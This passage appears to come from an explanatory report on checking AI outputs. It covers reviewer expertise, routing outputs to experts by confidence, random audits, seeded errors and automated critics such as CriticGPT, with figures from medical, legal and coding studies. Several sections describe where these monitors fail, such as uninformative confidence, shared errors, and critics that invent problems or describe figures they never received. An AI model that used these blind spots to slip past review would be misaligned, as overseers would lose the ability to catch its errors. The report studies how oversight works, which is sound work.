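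The experiment had no group of laypeople, but there was little need for one because anyone who could count the correct answers could work out the grade. A lack of knowledge therefore can't explain the teachers' errors. Low stakes may explain some of them, since each teacher graded a single invented exercise and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Even so, a qualified reviewer's signature is weak evidence that anyone corrected an error. One of the researchers, quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), said that people tend to assume, without testing it, that human oversight works.

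### What outsiders do to a good draft

The experiment at IG by Vendraminelli and colleagues, in which staff planned and wrote articles with or without AI, shows more clearly what subject knowledge contributes. According to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026), the 78 participants were 12 writers who produce such articles for the firm's website, 26 marketers and 40 technologists. The researchers designed the experiment in 2024, so the tools are now old.

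Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports average scores on a scale of 1 to 5. Without AI, the writers scored 3.82 for planning an article, the marketers 3.04 and the technologists 3.02. With AI, they scored 4.12, 4.18 and 4.05, so the gap closed. For writing the article with AI, the marketers scored 3.92, nearly matching the writers' 3.96. The technologists scored about 3.4 for writing, with or without AI.

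The technologists had trouble judging the AI's draft. Many pasted its text into their articles. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes how others made it worse by deleting marketing language they didn't recognize as useful, cutting articles below the length that suits search engines, and removing the lines that invite readers to act. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

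This evidence concerns producing work rather than reviewing it, and a dull article isn't wrong in the way a false legal claim is. But editing an AI draft requires deciding which parts are good. The technologists' deletions resemble false alarms, except that they acted on them without asking anyone.

The marketers' result is more encouraging for an office short of experts. They had never written these articles, but they knew what good marketing looked like, and with AI that was nearly enough. If reviewing works the same way, someone who has handled contracts for years without a law degree might review the contract clause much better than a software developer who has taken a course on AI. The experiment didn't test this, so it is a guess, but it suggests that an office should look for people with related experience before deciding that it needs a lawyer.

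### Whether experts lose the skill

Expert reviewers need to be able to do the work without AI, because they have to find what the AI missed on their own. If they stop working without AI, they may get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen as the doctor moves the camera. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

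Sánchez summarizes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers began using AI routinely. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The data run from September 2021 to March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

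The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study can't show that AI caused it. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and Sánchez notes that the mix of patients, the season or a general trend could also explain a change between two three-month periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about blaming AI alone (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network.

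*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) reports that evidence on whether doctors gain or lose skill over time is scarce. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the studies inconsistent and contrasts the observed fall in skill with a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. A loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry, but nobody has shown how often it happens or how long it lasts.

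A clinic that tracked only AI-assisted procedures could also easily miss a decline in its doctors' unassisted skill, because results with AI can improve at the same time. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Junior staff may never learn to catch AI errors. Olga Pirog, who led IG's data and AI work, told Harvard Business Review that companies that hire only experts to edit AI output will destroy their means of producing future experts, because people develop judgment by doing the work. She offered no data, but the radiology results make her claim plausible, since the people with the most experience reading images did best when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Pirog also thinks training should now focus more on what makes a piece of work good and less on practice in producing it. That might suit marketers who already know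 the field, but it is riskier for a trainee lawyer, who may need to draft many clauses before being able to notice that one is missing.

An office could check whether its experts have lost skill by having them do some work without AI and scoring the results. Sánchez proposes regular audits of this kind for clinicians, but notes that researchers still need to test whether they work as a safety measure.

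## Choosing which outputs an expert sees

At ten minutes each, a lawyer would need about 21 working days to review the office's 1,000 AI answers. Most offices that rely on experts will therefore send them only some of the output, and the errors the experts catch will depend on which outputs they see as well as on their skill.

### How escalation works

Escalation starts with a check of every output. A non-expert reviewer might read it, or software might score it. The result is the routing signal, and the office sends an output to the expert when this signal crosses a threshold, for example when the AI system's confidence is below 70%.

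An office can escalate outputs based on a fixed score, but the number escalated then varies with the workload, and a busy month can leave the lawyer with a queue. If the office instead sends the 200 most doubtful outputs, the lawyer's workload stays the same, but the standard for escalation changes. When staff produce 2,000 answers instead of 1,000, the lawyer sees a tenth of them instead of a fifth.

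The office also has to decide what happens to the outputs it doesn't send to the expert. It can use them as they are, leave the decision to the first reviewer, or use them now and have the expert check some of them later. Checking later works when mistakes can still be corrected, which is often impossible once an email has gone to a client.

Suppose the lawyer can review 200 of the 1,000 answers and catches 80% of the flawed ones they see. That rate is optimistic, given how often the experts in the previous section accepted wrong suggestions. If the signal is uninformative, the 200 answers contain 20 of the 100 flawed ones, and the lawyer catches 16. If the signal puts 60 flawed answers among the 200, the lawyer catches 48. To catch 48 without a useful signal, the lawyer would have to review 600 answers, which would take about 67 more hours.

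The untrained reviewer's flags from the first section can also help choose which answers the lawyer reads. That reviewer flagged 130 answers, 40 of them flawed. If the lawyer reads those 130 and another 70 chosen at random, they see about 45 flawed answers.

| How the office picks the 200 answers | Flawed answers among them | Caught by the lawyer | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, or with an uninformative signal | 20 | 16 | 84 |
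| The non-expert's 130 flags, plus 70 at random | 45 | 36 | 64 |
| With a signal that finds 60 flawed answers | 60 | 48 | 52 |
| With a perfect signal | 100 | 80 | 20 |

In general, if there are F flawed outputs, the signal sends a share r of them to the expert, and the expert catches a share c of those, the number of remaining errors is

F × (1 − r × c)

In the third row, raising the lawyer's catch rate (c) from 80% to 90% would catch 6 more errors, and raising the signal's share (r) from 60% to 70% would catch 8 more. An office with a good lawyer and a mediocre signal should usually work on the signal first.

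### What can serve as a signal

The easiest signal to get is the AI system's own confidence. An office can ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough for routing. A model that reported 90% confidence in all 1,000 of the office's answers would be perfectly calibrated, because 900 are sound, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the 100 flawed ones. Many models aren't well calibrated either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists frequently misstating confidence among the ways language models are unreliable.

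Disagreement between models is another signal, because if two models separately give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. Suppose a second model also gets 10% of the office's questions wrong, and its errors are unrelated to the first model's. The two would then disagree on at least 180 questions, including at least 90 of the 100 the first model got wrong. The lawyer has time to check that many. But if both models make the same mistake on half of those 100 questions, disagreement won't flag those 50 flawed answers. An office can't assume that shared errors are rare.

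High stakes can be a good reason to escalate an output, even though they don't indicate whether it is wrong. An answer with a 5% chance of an error that would cost $100,000 has an expected loss of $5,000, while one with a 40% chance of a $500 error has an expected loss of $200. An office that ranked its outputs by confidence alone would send the lawyer the second answer first. Ranking them by expected loss may catch fewer errors but avoid more harm. Stakes are also often easier to judge than correctness, since an employee who can't tell whether a clause is enforceable can usually see how much money the contract involves.

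The first reviewer may doubt an output because of something the model doesn't know, such as an odd request from a client. Relying on these doubts works only if reviewers notice that they are unsure. In the film-question experiments described earlier, people rarely admitted not knowing once they could consult AI, so an office that waits for staff to report doubts may receive few reports.

Escalation may also change how people treat the outputs they still review themselves. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or withheld it on some decisions. When the adviser sometimes withheld advice, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they did get, while others tended to accept less. The researchers chose at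 random when to withhold advice, and the advice was always appropriate, so the experiment can't show whether the self-described experts would also have accepted more bad advice. Still, a reviewer who believes somebody else has already dealt with the doubtful cases seems at real risk of accepting more bad outputs.

### Routing by confidence

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether confidence can show when to use a person's answer instead of an AI system's. They collected 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long documents and the ability to detect deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions, with at least three answering each one. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

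They dropped one set of questions that was too easy for the model, then used 40% of the rest to tune the routing rules and the other 952 questions to test them. The simplest rule used the model's answer if its confidence was above a cutoff and the people's majority answer otherwise. Other rules also used the people's confidence.

On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone out of 952 questions. The rules left 93% to 99% of the questions to the model.

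The gain was small partly because little improvement was possible. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between their answers would have been right about 78% of the time. The model was wrong on 31.1% of the questions, so sending one of its errors to these people would have produced another wrong answer about seven times out of ten.

The other reason is that the signal captured only 0.4 of the available 8.9 points. Xu and colleagues report that the model's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. On the deception questions, confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

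However, the model's low confidence did point to errors. On the questions where it was least confident, the bottom 10% or 20% of each set, it got only 37.7% right. But people mostly found the same questions hard. Working alone, they got just 28.4% right, and even a perfect choice between the two majority answers would have been right only 53.3% of the time.

The first of these results would matter more to an office sending outputs to a lawyer, because the lawyer may be able to answer questions that the model and the non-expert can't. On the roughly 12% of questions where the model was least confident, its error rate was twice its overall rate. If low confidence also doubled the error rate among the 200 answers sent to the lawyer, 40 of them would be flawed and the lawyer would catch 32. That is twice as many as with an uninformative signal, but well below the 48 in the example. This estimate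 is rough because the office's answers contain fewer errors than the model's answers to the test questions did, and the comparison rests on only 122 questions.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the low-confidence questions. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. In another condition, the model split each question into about nine parts on average and passed the ones it was unsure of to people. This helped with long documents but failed on the deception questions, because the parts covered the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and did not cover whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

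The gain of 0.4 points may not be real. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. They tested one model, which may have seen some of the public test questions in training, and all the participants were laypeople. They expect experts could produce quite different results, especially on the hard science questions.

The people and the model made different kinds of mistakes. In one set of deception questions, people were better at spotting manipulation and the model was better at spotting technical threats. That suggests using the type of question, as well as the model's confidence, to decide what an expert reviews. For example, an office could send every question about enforceability to the lawyer, however sure the assistant sounds.

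### When to automate, assist or delegate

Routing worked better in a fact-checking experiment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked which statements an AI should judge alone, which a person should judge, and whether that person should see the AI's assessment. Two of them also worked on the study, described earlier, of radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight.

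The statements came from a database based on Wikipedia, and 65.4% of them were true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers then adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 were true.

If the AI gives a statement a probability x of being true, its best guess is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person who sees x judges the statement correctly with probability V(x). The AI should therefore decide alone when its best guess is more likely to be right than V(x), and a person should decide otherwise.

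To measure V(x), the researchers had 1,501 Americans judge 30 statements each. Participants could search the web and earned money for correct answers. When the AI was completely unsure (an estimate of 0.5), participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When the AI's estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to copy it. They relied too much on their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure.

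The researchers then tested five policies on about 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides the confident cases; people decide the rest and see the AI's estimate | 74.9% |
| AI decides the confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its estimate | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see a simplified, three-level AI estimate | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
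| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Splitting the work raised accuracy by 1.6 points, a small but statistically reliable gain, and more than halved the average time people spent per statement compared with having them decide everything with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's estimate for the cases they still handled made almost no difference. In a similar setting, an office could therefore have its lawyer judge an escalated clause before seeing the assistant's answer and lose little accuracy.

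People added more here than in the study by Xu and colleagues, probably because they could search the web while GPT-4o answered from memory. Many current assistants can search too, so this advantage may have shrunk. Flagging the AI's doubtful cases helps only if the person who receives them can do better than the AI. This is a good reason to send legal questions to a lawyer rather than to a colleague with a search engine, since, as Reid and colleagues point out, checking a legal answer takes a qualified practitioner.

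The policy also treats every mistake as equally bad. An office that loses far more from accepting an invalid clause than from questioning a valid one should require much higher confidence before letting the AI decide alone.

### Sorting mammograms by risk

Both experiments used laypeople and invented tasks. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned in the previous section, tested routing with real patients and experts. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, whose researchers took part in the trial, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas in the images.

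Here a mammogram with a low score got less expert attention, but at least one radiologist still read every image. This scheme is much safer than one in which nobody looks at the low-risk outputs, but it saves less time, though the 44% cut in reading was large.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers to find out what each method missed. They define these as primary breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last scheduled one. HealthDay (2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two methods and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of roughly 11 cancers in a group of about 53,000 women. The trial met its aim of showing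 that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a set margin, but the difference does not prove that AI prevents interval cancers.

According to the medical reference service epocrates, the catch rate for cancers was 80.5% when screening used AI and 73.8% when it did not. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, a false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

The trial is strong evidence that an organization can use AI to direct expert time without letting more errors through. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the routing, because the radiologists also saw the AI's marks. A screening program also eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed, because the women become ill and see a doctor, whereas an office may never learn about a bad contract clause unless someone takes it to court.

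### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a scheme in which physicians review less as the AI system builds up a record. The state agreed to suspend some of its rules so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

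1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal after it has gone out.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The system must also escalate a case to a physician at any stage if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician too. The agreement also sets a fixed limit based on stakes, excluding controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes to treatment.

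In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That reason addresses the objection to the first phase but not to the third. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's analysis rated the cases in which physicians and its system disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The state office said it was too early for firm conclusions.

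TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, after five months, the system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious.

Out of 1,000 requests, the system would escalate 280, and physicians would consider 193 of those escalations necessary. They would also have questions about 65 of the 720 renewals it recommended. The system would therefore escalate about 75% of the 258 cases in which physicians saw a reason to step in, better than the 60% in the office example.

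That figure is probably too high, because the physicians judged each renewal using information the AI had gathered, and after seeing its recommendation. If the system never asked about a new side effect, the physician might not know there was anything to question. In the third phase, physicians would see about a third of all requests, made up of the 280 escalated cases and a sample of the rest. If the system performed as before, the sample would include only about 3 to 6 of the 65 renewals that physicians would have questioned. Wanting more lab results doesn't mean a renewal was harmful, but in the other 59 or so cases, nobody would ask for them unless a patient or pharmacist did.

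The first phase is also too small to rule out rare harm. As a rule of thumb, if n checks find no error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 250 patients that is 1.2%, or 12 serious errors per 1,000 renewals, even if the physicians never miss one. The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold that the system must meet before moving to the next phase.

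Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that Utah has since approved three more pilots in which AI could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

### Finding what the signal misses

An office that checks only the outputs it escalates learns nothing about the rest. If the assistant is confidently wrong about a certain type of clause, the lawyer never sees those answers, and the lack of corrections looks like good performance.

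A random audit addresses this by sending the expert some outputs that the signal would have let through. Suppose the office fills 20 of the lawyer's 200 places with outputs picked at random from those it would otherwise use without expert review. With the signal that finds 60 flawed answers, this would lose at most about 4 of the 48 catches. Each batch's audit would contain only about one flawed answer, too few to learn much from. After ten batches, the lawyer would have audited 200 answers and found about 9 flawed ones. With an uninformative signal, they would have found about 16, so the office could begin to tell a useful signal from a useless one.

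Utah's monthly sample would have the same problem with rare errors. If the system processed 1,000 renewals in a month and 10 contained a serious mistake, a 5% sample would miss all 10 about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Pooling several months would help, as long as the company hadn't changed the system in between.

Audits miss errors that the expert misses, so the office also needs to know the expert's catch rate. It can measure this with seeded errors, which are known flawed outputs mixed into the ordinary work. If the office seeds 20, the signal escalates 12 and the lawyer catches 10 of those, the signal's share is 60% and the lawyer's catch rate is 83%. Unlike a single count of errors caught, these two rates show which step needs work.

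Seeded errors have to resemble real ones. If somebody changes a figure in a sound answer, the model's confidence score still reflects the original answer, so a signal based on confidence can't detect the mistake. It is better to reuse flawed answers found in earlier audits, along with their original scores. These include only errors that somebody noticed, so the test will still be too easy. The office also has to make sure that nobody acts on a seeded answer.

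The expert shouldn't know which outputs are audits, seeds or ordinary escalations, since someone who expects a routine sample to be fine is likely to read it less carefully. The office should also repeat the audit whenever it changes its assistant, because a threshold tuned on one model's confidence may not suit another's.

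## What automated critics catch and what they miss

A confidence score can show that an answer is doubtful, but not what might be wrong with it. An automated critic flags a specific passage and gives an objection that a person can check.

### How a critic works

A critic is usually a language model, either a general one instructed to look for errors or one trained to do so. It receives the task along with the output, because an accurate answer can still fail to address the question. It returns comments, each attached to a passage from the output. For the contract clause, a useful comment would quote the sentence that cites a precedent and note that the case concerned a different kind of clause.

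A critic that has only the text depends on what its model learned in training, which may include the mistake that caused the error. Tools give it other evidence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had AI systems review scientific papers using the paper's files and code, a web search and a terminal to run programs. One review objected that a method for simulating molecules could fail unpredictably. It quoted the paper's description of a calculation and the line of code that performed it. It also reported that the code crashed on a difficult input, and quoted the software's documentation on that kind of failure. A scientist who doubts the objection can repeat the test.

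An automated critic that flags more problems tends to catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, as human reviewers do. Developers can adjust this balance through the critic's instructions or training, or by generating several critiques and choosing among them.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, so errors that the raters miss can end up being rewarded. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried to help the raters with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that looks for bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Its training had four main steps:

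1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to plant subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least one time in three.
2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug and whether it contained invented problems or trivial complaints.
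3. The researchers trained a second model to predict the contractors' ratings.
4. They trained the critic to write critiques that this second model rated highly.

Planting bugs in the code made the ratings more reliable, because contractors who knew what was wrong could easily tell whether a critique had found it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

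CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT instructed to criticize both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular software libraries. They acknowledge that some people could surely do better.

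The comparison favored CriticGPT somewhat, because it had trained on bugs planted in the same way. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. This advantage is smaller, and it was measured on bugs that a person had already spotted.

The researchers also tested teams in which a contractor could delete, edit or add to CriticGPT's comments. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. Contractors often deleted comments but added them less often, so their main contribution in this experiment was to remove false alarms.

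To control how much the critic flagged, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and picked the one with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it quoted. With a larger bonus, they picked longer critiques, which found more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. An organization could use a small bonus for routine work and a larger one for important work without retraining the critic.

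CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The gap partly reflects CriticGPT's ability to pick out answers worth a second look, because the first group contained only answers it had objected to. That ability would help an office choose which answers to send to a lawyer, though about three-quarters of the objections didn't turn up a serious problem.

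The code in these tests was mostly short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines. They also describe the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints as still quite high.

### Code review in daily use

By late 2025, OpenAI was using an automated critic to review far more code than people could. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the critic, which comments on pull requests (proposed changes to a program). It can read the rest of the program and run code. When the researchers gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

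They deliberately gave up some of the catch rate to make the comments more reliable, because programmers bypass a tool that wastes their time. By their reasoning, a comment is worth making if this value is above zero:

p × S − V − (1 − p) × A

Here p is the probability that the comment is right, S is what fixing the error saves, V is the cost of checking the comment, and A is the extra damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking a comment takes $20 of a lawyer's time and a false alarm costs another $30 in delay and lost trust. If the error would cost $500, the comment is worth making when its chance of being right is above about 9%. If the error would cost $50, the chance has to be above about 63%. A single threshold for every document would therefore make the critic flag too little in big contracts or too much in small ones.

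The automated reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Programmers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people and 52.7% of its comments overall. In October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

These figures suggest that programmers find about half of the comments useful. We can't calculate a catch rate from them, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed, and a programmer may act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one. Trębacz and colleagues also measured how many known problems the reviewer could find again, but that test leaves out errors nobody had found. Their report that fewer accepted changes have needed bug fixes afterward is more relevant, though they give no numbers. They warn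 that teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first asked a model to find bugs in the changed lines of code and got many vague suggestions and invented errors. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system that replaced it. Up to seven AI reviewers each check one area, such as security or documentation, and a coordinating model then removes duplicates, drops doubtful findings and posts a single review. The engineers found that the most valuable part of the instructions was the list of things not to flag, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions.

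They also assign more reviewers to higher-stakes changes. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one general reviewer and the coordinator, while any change to security-related files gets the full set of reviewers.

In its first month, Cloudflare's review system completed 131,246 reviews, averaging about 1.2 findings and $1.19 per review. Engineers overrode it on only 0.6% of proposed changes. The low override rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because the system leans toward approval and lets through a change with a single warning, so engineers seldom have anything to override. Cloudflare says the AI reviewers regularly struggle to judge a system's overall design, check effects on other systems and find errors that depend on precise timing.

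Automated critics did less well in a test on real code. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared AI reviewers on 200 pull requests for which experts had verified 1,505 comments. The score combined the share of the experts' comments that a system reproduced with the share of its own comments that matched theirs. The best system scored 25.1%, and the same model in a general coding tool scored 11.6%. The best system used a separate filter that tried to refute each comment using only the changed code, not the AI reviewer's investigation. The filter could delete comments but not add any. Some unmatched comments may have been valid points that the experts didn't make, but even so, a score of 25% leaves a lot for a human reviewer to find.

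### Critics outside code

Automated critics have an advantage in checking code because they can often run it to see what happens. They have fewer such tests for a contract or a research paper.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. For example, some edits reversed a conclusion or made a number in the abstract contradict a table. The evidence needed to spot each error stayed in the paper. Two AI models asked to review the papers found 12.1% of the errors. When the prompt also told them to check numbers and claims against the tables and figures, they found 22.2%.

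Results varied by type of error. With the ordinary prompt and only the text, one model caught 67% of the statistical claims that contradicted themselves, such as a result called "significant" when its p-value was too high. It caught 36% of the contradictory numbers, while the other model caught 1%. Neither caught any reversed trends. The models caught fewer errors when they were given the figures. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models hadn't received.

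The AI systems in Litvak's test, described earlier, caught a larger share of the errors planted in psychology papers than Alharbi's models caught in their test. The two tests used different papers, errors and systems, and neither of Alharbi's models was among the strongest available in 2026. A buyer should therefore be wary of a catch rate measured on somebody else's documents. Telling a critic what to compare takes almost no effort, and an office that does so will probably catch more errors than one that asks for a general opinion.

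In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, and 79% of those from the worst. The three AI reviewers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) scored between 82% and 86%. The AI reviewers' correct criticisms tended to be more important than the best human's, so although GPT-5.2 made more mistakes, 60% of its criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human's.

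The limit of five criticisms per paper may have helped the AI reviewers by keeping them to their strongest points. Reviewing papers also suits a critic because almost any draft has something to criticize. In an office where 90% of the answers are sound, a critic that always objected would be wrong most of the time. Kim and colleagues traced most of the AI reviewers' wrong criticisms to misunderstanding a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long files, and treating minor issues as serious.

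Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, tested critics in several fields on both flawed and sound solutions, which gives false alarms as well as catch rates. They also compared each explanation of an error with an expert's description of it. These are the results for o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025:

| Type of solution | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Errors correctly explained |
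|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 78.1% | 0% | 66.2% |
| Advanced science questions | 95.8% | 44.5% | 61.8% |
| Theorem-based math and science problems | 98.9% | 23.2% | 74.7% |
| Programming problems | 97.8% | 3.5% | not measured |

In science, the model flagged nearly half of the sound solutions, so the first column alone doesn't show that it was better at science than at medicine. It also flagged many flawed solutions without identifying what was wrong with them, which would give a non-expert a misleading reason for the warning.

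The field is only one reason for these differences. The medical errors were GPT-4's own mistakes, while experts edited most of the flawed science solutions to make them more likely to fool a non-expert. Still, the medical questions were hard for people too. A clinician given the same task flagged 44% of the flawed answers and wrongly rejected 8% of the sound ones.

In law, Claude models were the best at explaining errors and o3-mini did unusually poorly, although the test covered only ten legal questions. The best critic for an office's software may therefore not be the best critic for its contracts. In Lojban, an artificial language with few speakers, every model did much worse than human experts, probably because the models' training data contained little of it.

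Critics also struggle when a conclusion is right but the reasoning is wrong. Recchia and colleagues gave o3-mini, acting as a critic, and human programmers explanations that correctly said whether a program worked but contained other errors. o3-mini identified the error in 24% of cases and the programmers in 26%. For example, an assistant could correctly tell the office that a clause is enforceable but cite an irrelevant case, and the mistake would matter as soon as someone relied on the case.

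### Finding errors and giving useful advice

A critic that finds many errors can still give poor advice. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested this on 100 olympiad math problems, of which a small Google model answered 52 correctly. A critic accepted or rejected each answer, and after a rejection the model read the critique and tried once more.

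| Critic | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 of 100 |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58 of 100 |
| Stronger model from another family | 56% | 2% | 64 of 100 |
| Weak model from another family | 4% | 0% | 52 of 100 |

The model reviewing its own work had by far the highest catch rate, but its net gain of six right answers could be due to chance. Of the 59 solutions it rejected, only nine went from wrong to right, and 23 went from one wrong answer to another. It also rejected 18 right answers. This did little damage, mainly because the original model kept its answer in 15 of those cases. In the other three, it switched to a wrong answer.

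The stronger critic from another family rejected only 28 solutions, repaired 12 and spoiled none. The weak critic, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, changed nothing and doubled the computation.

Suppose two critics, one with the self-reviewer's rejection rates and one with the stronger outside model's, each check the office's 1,000 answers, and the lawyer has time to read 200. The first critic would flag about 400 answers, of which 85 are flawed and 315 are sound. If the lawyer read 200 of those at random, they would see about 43 flawed answers. The second critic would flag about 74 answers, of which 56 are flawed and 18 are sound, and the lawyer could read them all. Because the lawyer's time is limited, they would see more flawed answers with the second critic, even though it catches fewer.

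This is a small pilot with only one model solving the problems. Tanveer counted the outside critic's unreadable reviews, 16% of the total, as acceptances, so its catch rate might otherwise have been higher. The difference in final accuracy between the self-reviewer and the outside critic could be due to chance, but the difference in false alarms is too large for that.

### Shared errors

How many errors a critic and a human reviewer catch together depends on whether they miss the same ones. Suppose a critic catches 60 of the office's 100 flawed answers and the untrained reviewer catches 40. If their misses are unrelated, the reviewer also catches 40% of the 40 answers the critic missed, or 16, leaving 24. If the reviewer catches only answers the critic also caught, all 40 remain.

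With F flawed outputs and two checks that catch shares a and b of them, the number remaining when the misses are unrelated is

F × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Multiplying the miss rates of several checks overstates their combined benefit when they tend to miss the same errors. With three checks that each catch 60% of errors, about 6 errors out of 100 would remain if their misses were unrelated, but 40 would remain if they all missed the same ones.

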